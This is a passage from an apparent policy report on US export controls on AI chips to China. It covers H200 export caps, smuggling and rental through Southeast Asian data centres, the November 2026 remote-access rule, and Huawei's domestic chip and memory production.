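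Running a model is different, because the usual bottleneck is how fast the chip can fetch parameters from memory. An H200 can store parameters in four bits instead of eight, which halves the amount of data to fetch, and then calculate in eight. It therefore gets much of the benefit of FP4 without FP4 circuits.

These details explain why estimates of the H200's value differ so widely. Nvidia advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 at running models. The institute found that a factor of 2 came from comparing FP4 with FP8, 3.5 from giving the H200s a poor network, and 2.5 from ignoring the Blackwells' higher price. Correcting for all three reduces the advantage to 1.7 times. For some large models it could still reach 5 times, and a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than a B300 cluster of equal power.

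AI developers took three to four years to adopt earlier number formats widely, and Blackwell's version of FP4 became available in 2025. If FP4 follows the same pattern, the H200s that China buys now will be less powerful relative to American chips by about 2028, when Anthropic's scenarios are set.

### The H200 rule and what came of it

The January 2026 rule that made H200 sales to China possible also limited them. A company may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to US customers. It must also certify that the exports will not delay any US order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US users.

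The Institute for Progress estimated that the cap would allow around one million chips. About 2.1 million H200s had been sold worldwide, roughly 75% of them for use in the United States, and half of that is about 790,000. The institute then added a much smaller number of AMD's comparable chips and a margin for error. One million chips would provide about four times as much compute as China could produce for itself in 2026. The institute's October figures, which include a higher estimate of Chinese output, imply that a million H200s would cut the gap in new chips from 31x to about 12x if nothing were smuggled.

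Other forecasts assumed greater volumes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considered exports of three million H200s in 2026, which would give China more compute than it could make domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. By January, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

By the end of May, Washington had approved about 879,000 chips, close to the number the institute thought the cap would permit, but very few had arrived by July.

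Chinese import approval was one obstacle to H200 sales. Nvidia restarted production and made about 250,000 more H200s, but reportedly stopped in early March while it waited for the Chinese authorities to allow imports. Later that month, Huang said Nvidia had the approvals and would start again. Even so, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites Reuters reporting that H200 sales were repeatedly stalled, reviewed or narrowed after the United States had approved them. Many Chinese commentators worried that the chips would make the country's AI dependent on a supply that Washington could cut off at any time.

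The forecasters were right that Chinese companies would want H200s, and the Institute for Progress was close on how many Washington might license. Forecasts of how many would arrive were less accurate. In October 2025 the institute expected China's restrictions on foreign chips to be short-lived or to shrink, because Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand. Its December paper noted that China had not restricted the H200. But Beijing accepted the chip shortage at least until July 2026.

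In the first half of 2026, the gap in new chips was probably closer to the 11x or 12x expected under a ban with smuggling than to the roughly 7x expected if the cap had also been fully used, with the same amount of smuggling. That amount is uncertain. Nanos and colleagues say their data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing a combined 1.5 gigawatts or more of power ended up in China.

The unused approvals could still matter in 2028 because Beijing could admit the chips later, which is presumably why Rhodium Group's tight scenario withdraws the licences. Selling or renting compute to China requires both governments' consent. Beijing limited its companies' purchases of H200s and might also limit their dependence on American clouds, which raises a doubt about Rhodium's transactional scenario.

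### Whether a chip sold to China is one fewer for Americans

Chip sales to China can narrow the gap in computing power. They always add to China's total, and they may also reduce the American total if manufacturers cannot make enough chips for everyone.

The Institute for Progress found little evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock of H200s would deprive American buyers of chips. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s combined fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwells.

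But H200s were still useful. Their typical rental price rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, and Nvidia said the Hopper chips in cloud data centres were fully in use. The price China was offered for H200s was below the $30,000 to $34,000 that online sellers charged, though well above the $17,000 to $19,000 that some customers reportedly paid. Some American companies might have bought more at the price China was offered, but only Nvidia's private order books could show whether they would have.

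The evidence is much stronger for newly made H200s, which use memory that could go into better chips. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while a B200, one of the main Blackwell chips, needs eight of the same type. If the supply of stacks is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China means making 75,000 fewer B200s.

The loss is larger when measured in computing power. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion FP8 operations per second, so three-quarters of a B200 performs about 3,375 trillion. The H200 that replaces it performs 1,979 trillion. American buyers could therefore lose up to 1.7 units of computing power for every unit China gains.

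Chip production and packaging capacity were scarce in 2026, as well as memory. TSMC said demand for its 3-nanometre production, which makes the newest AI chips, was three times what it could supply. Its capacity for packaging processors and memory together was also full, and all three big memory makers had sold their HBM output for the year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reported that AI companies planning to expand named chip manufacturing as the main bottleneck. When Nvidia stopped making H200s in March, it reportedly used the capacity for its new Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand. This switch would be direct evidence of a trade-off between making H200s and supplying American customers.

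The figure of 1.7 is a maximum because it assumes that the supply of memory cannot grow and that every lost B200 would have gone to an American customer. If only three-quarters of them had, in line with the US share of the world's AI compute, the United States would lose about 1.3 units for each unit China gained. Vera Rubin chips use a newer type of memory, so switching production between them and H200s takes time. Nvidia might also get extra capacity from TSMC at the expense of other customers. This would reduce American AI compute if Google lost the capacity, but would only reduce iPhone production if Apple did.

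The effect on the American side is also fairly small. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made for China by early March could have displaced at most about 190,000 B200s, or less than 3% of the American-designed compute that the institute expected for the year. As long as those H200s sat in a warehouse, the capacity the United States had given up to make them added nothing to China's computing power.

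The B30A calculations show the same pattern. If China bought 26% of Nvidia's planned output and manufacturers could replace every chip sold, the gap would fall from 31x to 4.0x. If production were fixed, it would fall to 3.3x. American cloud companies have good reason to object to sales that displace their own supply, but most of the narrowing comes from the chips that China gains.

When data centres are full, each chip rented to a Chinese firm leaves one fewer for American customers. But the American owner keeps the chip and can rent it to someone else when the contract ends. Manufacturing chips for China may also take less supply from American customers by 2028. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the three big memory makers, are building new HBM factories that should begin mass production in 2027 at the earliest. Whether they ease the shortage depends on American demand, which has so far grown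 faster than supply.

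## Smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad

An export licence governs the sale of a server, but once the server has gone to an approved buyer in Malaysia, the US government depends largely on that buyer's word about where it goes next and who uses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical ways to police chips, notes that the US controls assume someone can check how a chip is used after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep restricted firms off cloud services. The controls themselves do not provide these abilities.

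Chinese firms could also get American chips through smugglers, which was illegal, or rent them in data centres abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Renting was legal because BIS had issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips.

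### How many chips smugglers took to China

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, and a B200 needs about 2 kilowatts. On those assumptions, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s, which are equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, but it covered only the period up to the end of 2025.

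SemiAnalysis reports that more AI chips leave the countries that make them than turn up in data centres outside China. Most of its evidence is private, but Nanos and colleagues published the part from customs records. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

Much of that mismatch comes from how the two governments record trade. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the product. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's statistics as an import from Taiwan, but in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. The mismatch shows that many servers took an indirect route, but not that they contained banned chips. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China is allowed to buy.

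The stronger evidence is the average value per unit of the Indonesian and Malaysian shipments, which was $350,000 to $450,000 and rose steeply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. Their argument is persuasive, but an average cannot show which AI chips the servers held or whether anyone had a licence for them. Licensed H200s probably explain little of the value of these shipments, since very few had arrived by July.

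From these records, Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. That would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips at the usual eight per server. Even if all the chips were B200s, they would need only about 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the firm's total. The rest depends on data that outsiders cannot check, including data on re-exports from the United States, which the firm believes are the largest source.

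The two estimates may still be compatible. If those 220,000 chips were B200s, they would equal about 500,000 H100s. Adding them to Epoch AI's figure through 2025 gives nearly 1.2 million, close to the bottom of the range that 1.5 gigawatts implies. The top of the range is harder to believe, because it would be 60% of ChinaTalk's central estimate of all compute available to Chinese firms, and ChinaTalk attributes most of that compute to domestic and rented chips.

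### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Criminal cases give a lower bound on smuggling, since they cover only what investigators have found. The largest concerns Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged one of its co-founders and two other people, but not the company itself, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of the scheme. If the allegation is right, this one scheme was almost a quarter the size of the trade that SemiAnalysis found in the 2026 customs records.

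Smuggling and renting can overlap in one company. Megaspeed, now on the Entity List, is suspected of diverting chips and also rented computing power to Chinese companies. According to a headline in The Information, its connections made possible more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. An inspector can count chips to check whether they are still in the building, but needs the operator's records to learn who uses them over the network.

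BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they are or could become involved in diversion. It will presume denial of applications to sell them American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say in the listing that diversion occurred. BIS has not publicly established that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* reports that the company has denied wrongdoing.

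The case also shows how slowly BIS can move. According to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected the site with Singaporean officials in June 2025. The listing came 17 months after the inspection, within two weeks of Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia and only hours after the board reinstated him. The timing suggests that the scandal sped up the decision.

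### How much Chinese firms rented

Rented chips do not cross the Chinese border, so they cannot be counted from customs records. The evidence comes mainly from contracts, loans and press reports. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. A year later the newspaper said Chinese AI developers favoured Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*. It added that leading Chinese laboratories still relied heavily on Nvidia chips, above all for the early stages of training, which need the most compute.

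Banks have arranged $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared among several lenders) for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023, according to the French bank Natixis, cited in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Natixis attributed only $3.6 billion of this to projects with Chinese owners and tenants. That is probably too narrow a measure of renting by Chinese companies, because when the November rule took effect, lenders were considering four loans totalling $7.8 billion to operators that serve such companies.

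The business also extends beyond Southeast Asia. PaleBlueDot, a Californian firm that rents out Nvidia chips, was seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu.

None of these figures converts precisely into a number of chips, but they fit the earlier estimate that rented chips could make up over a third of China's compute.

### What the November rule requires

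The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips that a data centre needs to rent out compute, rather than simply declaring renting to be an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad now needs a licence if they know the chips will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or Macau. The same requirement applies when the data centre's customer is a company from another country under a US arms embargo.

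The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such a customer later, even if the chips have changed hands since they left the United States. Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the requirement either. American rules usually exempt foreign goods with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), added up across all the chips that serve Chinese customers at one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres are linked if they share resources and balance work as a single system. Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of those chips needed to reach it.

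| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Equivalent hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 95 servers of eight chips |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 | 42 servers of eight chips |
| B300 | about 60,000 | 200 | just under three racks of 72 chips |

A Chinese customer could rent 760 H100s at one site without triggering the rule. That is a low threshold compared with the largest American training runs at the end of 2025, which used about 100,000 chips, more than 130 times as many. At 40% of their maximum speed, a realistic rate for training, 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the amount above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities".

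The second part of the rule requires a licence to bring the chips into Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if they file the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports must be monthly. The exemption applies only to this country requirement, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but still needs one to serve ByteDance above the threshold.

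Data centres that already provided that much compute to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Operators that want to expand or replace their chips have good reason to comply, but those with full buildings and no plans to grow have less to lose. Morrison Foerster also says some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, so operators cannot be sure whether their past business exposes them to penalties.

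BIS will review licence applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, so the rule could lead to either of the regimes Rhodium Group describes. If BIS refuses nearly everyone, Chinese firms will lose most of their rented compute outside the United States. If it approves American cloud companies and refuses their competitors, the result will be close to the transactional regime.

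### The first three weeks

Suppliers reacted before BIS had time to decide many applications. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that their orders would not ship. One cloud executive complained to the Financial Times of "sheer chaos" because the 90 days were passing and nobody knew how to apply for a licence. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) cites a CNBC report that more of the chips have been listed for resale since BIS announced the rule.

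Lenders also became cautious. Banks and funds delayed or further reviewed four loans worth $7.8 billion to operators that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Most of that money was for Bridge Data Centres, which is owned by the investment firm Bain Capital and used to supply Megaspeed. Bridge was seeking $6.6 billion, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Citi and JPMorgan had already added export-control terms to Bridge's loan, according to *Citi and JPMorgan reportedly add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026).

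Aolani, a Singapore cloud company and one of the smaller borrowers, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. Reports differ on whether banks have stopped its credit of roughly $500 million or only asked more questions. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, has paused its plan to sell shares in the United States.

The caution has also affected projects with no obvious Chinese customer. Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company that Nvidia is helping to develop, signed a loan agreement for up to $3.1 billion in September. It has not drawn any of the money, and its lenders are asking whether the chips can legally enter Indonesia.

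Faisal found no report of a cancelled loan, and bankers told Reuters they were not abandoning the region. Data centre borrowers in the Asia-Pacific raised $36.9 billion between January and December 2, 45% more than in 2025. But nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the total is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

So far, uncertainty has probably held back more compute than refused licences. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith who advises on such deals, expects lenders to demand proof of a licence before they release money for chips. If BIS approves many applications, lending could recover within months. If it refuses or delays them, projects due to open in 2027 or 2028 may not have chips.

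### What the rule does not reach

The country requirement should make it harder for smugglers to get new chips in Southeast Asia, but it does nothing about chips re-exported from the United States. If those are the largest source of smuggled chips, as SemiAnalysis believes, tighter rules in five other countries will reduce smuggling less than one might expect from the attention on Malaysia and Singapore.

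Chinese companies can still legally use data centres that they build in the United States, and rent chips below the threshold at sites that are not linked, without a licence. Many small, separate clusters are a poor substitute for a large one in training a frontier model, because the chips must constantly exchange results. They are much more useful for running finished models, since each can serve its own users.

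The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. ByteDance and Alibaba both run large recommender systems and develop frontier models, and can use the same chips for both. In tests that Ansari cites, software distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. But training a recommender system is also AI training, and researchers have not systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

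BIS cannot monitor all of this itself, so the rule requires chip exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Banks have begun to do the same for their borrowers. Private firms can check far more customers than BIS can, and a bank with $1 billion at stake will check carefully. But they see mostly what customers show them, and they may check less carefully once licences become routine.

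Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, a lower standing in the US export-control system and new licence requirements for chips. Malaysia and Singapore have much to lose, so the threat may lead their customs officers and police to help BIS. Imposing the penalties would also hurt American companies. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though that includes some sales to Taiwan and China.

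### Two bills and the location of a chip

Congress is considering bills that would deal with each route. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let BIS control a foreign customer's use of a chip over a network as well as the chip's movement. BIS could then act against a rental contract directly, even if the data centre never needed another chip. The bill might also cover Chinese firms that use data centres in the United States. Because the power would be in statute, a later administration could decline to use it but could not argue that BIS lacked it.

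The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. It would bar exports of advanced chips that lack a way to verify their location, and would require sellers to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

The simplest way to verify a chip's location is to measure delay. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, such a reply means the chip cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply could mean either smuggling or a bad connection, since extra delay makes a chip seem farther away than it is. A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be, because a chip can seem nearer than it is only if someone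 has extracted its secret code.

This would give BIS a list of missing chips to investigate, so it would no longer have to rely on customs averages. But it would not show who was using a chip that had stayed in Singapore. Some researchers propose to find that out with meters inside the chip that count its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so even a project that began now would finish in mid-2032 at the earliest. Location checks could come sooner, but checks on new chips would not find chips already smuggled.

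### The case for supervised rental

Some people who want to limit Chinese AI still prefer renting to a complete ban, mainly because the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer. The owner also has records of how many chips the customer uses, for how long and how they are connected. Ansari rates monitoring with such records as possible today, because cloud companies already collect them for billing. Renting also earns money for the chips' owners and gives Chinese developers less reason to buy from Huawei. Huang has long argued similarly that selling them chips keeps them dependent on American technology.

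The main reply is that a cut-off cannot undo a training run. Once a developer has trained a model and copied its parameters to China, ending the contract only stops it from training later models on those chips. If a developer rents chips to run a model for customers, losing access stops the service unless the developer can move it to other chips. The power to cut off access is therefore more useful against a company that rents chips to serve users than against one that rents them to train models.

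Who holds that power also matters. A small cloud company that has borrowed heavily to build for one Chinese tenant has a strong incentive to keep that tenant because, as Purush points out, it may still have to pay for electricity, construction and interest if the contract fails. Large American cloud companies have many other customers and are easier for Washington to supervise. But each sees only its own part of a customer's work, and Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several others.

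Supervised rental is thus a reasonable way to let Chinese firms run models while keeping some leverage over them, but it does little to stop them from training frontier models unless the supervisor can distinguish training from running models and limits the size of training runs in advance. The November rule lets BIS set such conditions through licences, but by early December operators still had little guidance on how to apply.

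## How many AI chips China can make itself

Chinese developers depend more on Chinese factories as Washington closes more routes to foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Ascends are much weaker, so Huawei's total is only 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. About a third of the Ascends contain foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the United States banned its sale or has since obtained through smugglers.

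### Design, fabrication and yield

Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Unlike earlier Ascends, it can also calculate with 4-bit numbers (FP4), at about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300. The gap is smaller after adjusting for price. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the 950 costs about $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but about the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed is usually what limits how fast a chip can run a model.

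On paper, the 950 is weaker than the chip it replaces, the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations took this weaker design, when Huawei announced it, as a sign that the company was struggling to make advanced chips in China. A teardown of the 910C supports that reading, because it found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC in Taiwan. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

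SMIC cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) ones. These cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC has to build up a single layer from several exposures, and each extra one takes time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more than its current one. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

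TSMC also has more than 11 times as much capacity for processes finer than 7 nanometres as SMIC and Huawei have at 7 nanometres, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026).

Many of the dies SMIC makes do not work. The share that do is the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

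*yield ≈ e<sup>−(defects per mm² × die area in mm²)</sup>*

In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre AI die. By the same formula, it would yield about 18% on a die the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) and 35% on one the size of the 950's (400 square millimetres). Huawei seems to have accepted a weaker chip to get more working silicon from each wafer, the disc on which a factory prints its dies. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress cited estimates of 5% to 20% for Ascend yields, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

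### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter bottleneck. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the months before the US banned exports to China in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of this year's production shows how Huawei has stretched its supply.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
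| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor dies. Huawei designed the PR for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. Huawei saves the scarce HBM for the DT, which is better at generating answers.

Nearly all Chinese HBM comes from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and that it will reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even with this growth, Chinese HBM in 2028 would be enough for Huawei chips equivalent to only about one million H100s, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, will compete for the same memory.

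That 1% is probably too low as a forecast of everything Huawei can make without foreign parts, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR. The 950PR provides over 40% of Huawei's computing power this year, according to Epoch AI's figures. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei will also split its next chip, the Ascend 960, into a DT and a PR. If the 960PR also uses no HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 could be well above one million H100-equivalents, though much of it would suit only some kinds of work.

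Analysts disagree about how good CXMT's memory is. *Escape Velocity*, by the industry analyst firm Futurum, puts CXMT one generation behind SK Hynix, with the next generation, HBM4, planned for 2027. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind, and Goujon and colleagues call CXMT's plans unproven. For 2028, the quantity of HBM available matters more than which of these assessments is right. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

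CXMT is well funded. The AI boom has raised its revenue by making ordinary memory scarce and expensive, and the company sold shares to the public in July 2026. Its share of the world's capacity for DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM is built, has grown from 10% to over 16% since 2024.

### Packaging, large systems and software

Packaging joins the processor dies and memory into a finished chip. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970 in late 2028. Since SMIC's next process adds so little, most of that fourfold gain has to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have long experience in packaging, but a large package is harder to assemble and wastes more good silicon when it fails.

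Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack layers of processor circuits. The United States does not control much of the equipment this needs. But the first Ascend chip to use the technique should arrive in 2030, too late to affect the balance in 2028. Nvidia plans to ship its own stacked chips in 2028.

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its new SuperPoD connects 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. All 72 of Nvidia's chips can exchange data at full speed at once. In the SuperPoD, distant chips share links that can become congested, so programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

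Huawei's software, CANN, is also years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that software for Ascends already supports DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro. Chinese chips can therefore ease the shortage sooner for running models than for training them.

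### How the 4% and 2% were calculated

Anthropic cites Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chris McGuire, who wrote the analysis, multiplied each chip's total processing performance, as listed in the two companies' published plans, by an estimate of how many the company would make. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire explains that total computing power is the right measure because developers can, up to a point, link many weaker chips together.

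McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2027, and worked out two cases for Huawei.

| | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute | Huawei chips in 2027 | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median case | 1 million | Under 3% | 2 million | 1% |
| High case | 2 million | 4% | 4 million | 2% |

Anthropic's figures are therefore the high case. Huawei's share falls even as its production doubles, because Nvidia makes more chips each year and each new generation is much more powerful. McGuire expected Huawei, by contrast, to be selling only the 950 in 2027.

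Huawei has since done better than the median case in two ways. First, Epoch AI now thinks it made 800,000 chips in 2025. That matches McGuire's high case, which was twice the highest public estimate of the time. Much of the extra output came from stockpiled foreign parts, so it may not last. Second, Huawei's next training chip, the 960DT, should arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). If every Ascend made in 2027 were a 960, the 2% would become about 4%. But Huawei has admitted that it cannot meet demand, and a better design does not increase its supply of memory.

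Goujon and colleagues give the highest estimates, but they count only processor dies. They expect China to make enough dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if yields are poor and AI chips get a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity, and enough for over 6 million if the yield is 50% and AI chips get half the capacity. Without enough memory, most of those dies would never become finished chips. By McGuire's arithmetic, 6 million chips would equal about 3% of Nvidia's computing power if they were Ascend 950s, and 6% if they were 960s.

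Bernstein analysts estimated that the other Chinese chip designers together make half as much as Huawei. Counting them would raise a 4% share to 6%, though also counting Google's and Amazon's chips would lower it again.

Now that Huawei depends on SMIC, the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips is about 7x, and Epoch AI expects it to be 17.5x in 2027. The 2027 figure seems to compare Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's 950. Against a 960 that arrives on the new schedule, the gap would be about 9x. Epoch AI's older *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the gap had narrowed from about 10x in 2018 to 3x, but its Chinese example was the 910C, which used Taiwanese dies.

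### What a weak or strong ramp would require by 2028

These estimates make it possible to say roughly what would have to happen for China's output to disappoint or impress by 2028.

| | Weak ramp | Strong ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | Yields stay low and phones take most of the 7-nanometre capacity | Yields reach about 50% and AI chips get half the capacity |
| Memory | CXMT expands HBM about a year late | Several times the HBM Epoch AI expects, or many more chips that do without it |
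| Design | The 960 is late or scarce | Huawei makes the 960 in millions |
| Huawei's output in 2028 | 0.5 to 1 million H100-equivalents | About 6 million H100-equivalents |
| Share of Nvidia's output | 1% or less | About 6% |

In the strong case, China makes the 6 million dies that Goujon and colleagues think possible, and all of them go into 960s, each about as powerful as an H100. The main reason to doubt this is memory. Epoch AI expects China to make enough HBM for one million H100-equivalents, about a sixth of what Huawei would need. Smuggling is unlikely to make up the difference. To reach 11% of Nvidia's output, Huawei would have to smuggle more than $40 billion of HBM in a year, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

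A large increase in Chinese chip production is more plausible by 2030 than by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if China built far more memory capacity than most analysts expect. Rhodium Group's range for 2030 under tight controls, from 17x down to 5x, depends on such growth, most of which would come after 2028.

### Equipment and servicing

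Controls on chipmaking equipment determine how fast SMIC and CXMT can expand. The strictest control covers EUV machines, which the Netherlands has kept from China since 2019 at Washington's urging. Other equipment is easier to get. David Feith, a supporter of strict controls at the Hudson Institute, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that China still buys enormous amounts from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and from American firms that export from plants abroad. In the same testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), he criticised the Trump administration for shelving a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries, after Beijing threatened to retaliate. A Chinese company on the Entity List can therefore still buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not named.

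The proposed MATCH Act is meant to make allies match American limits on chipmaking equipment. If the Netherlands and Japan refused, it would apply US law to foreign machines that rely on American technology. It would also restrict servicing and spare parts for controlled machines already in Chinese factories. Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

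For 2028, the servicing provision may matter more than any ban on sales. A sales ban only stops China from adding machines, and a machine ordered in 2027 would contribute little by 2028. But without maintenance from ASML or Tokyo Electron, the machines SMIC and CXMT already use would become less accurate and eventually fail. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long that would take. China could respond by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or the magnets that toolmakers need, and Goujon and colleagues say the bill is already a point of contention in talks between the two governments.

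Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly but cannot yet replace foreign ones. Foreign suppliers still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market. Naura, the largest Chinese supplier, makes tools for nearly every step of chipmaking except lithography, where SMIC most needs help.

### Chinese designs made in foreign foundries

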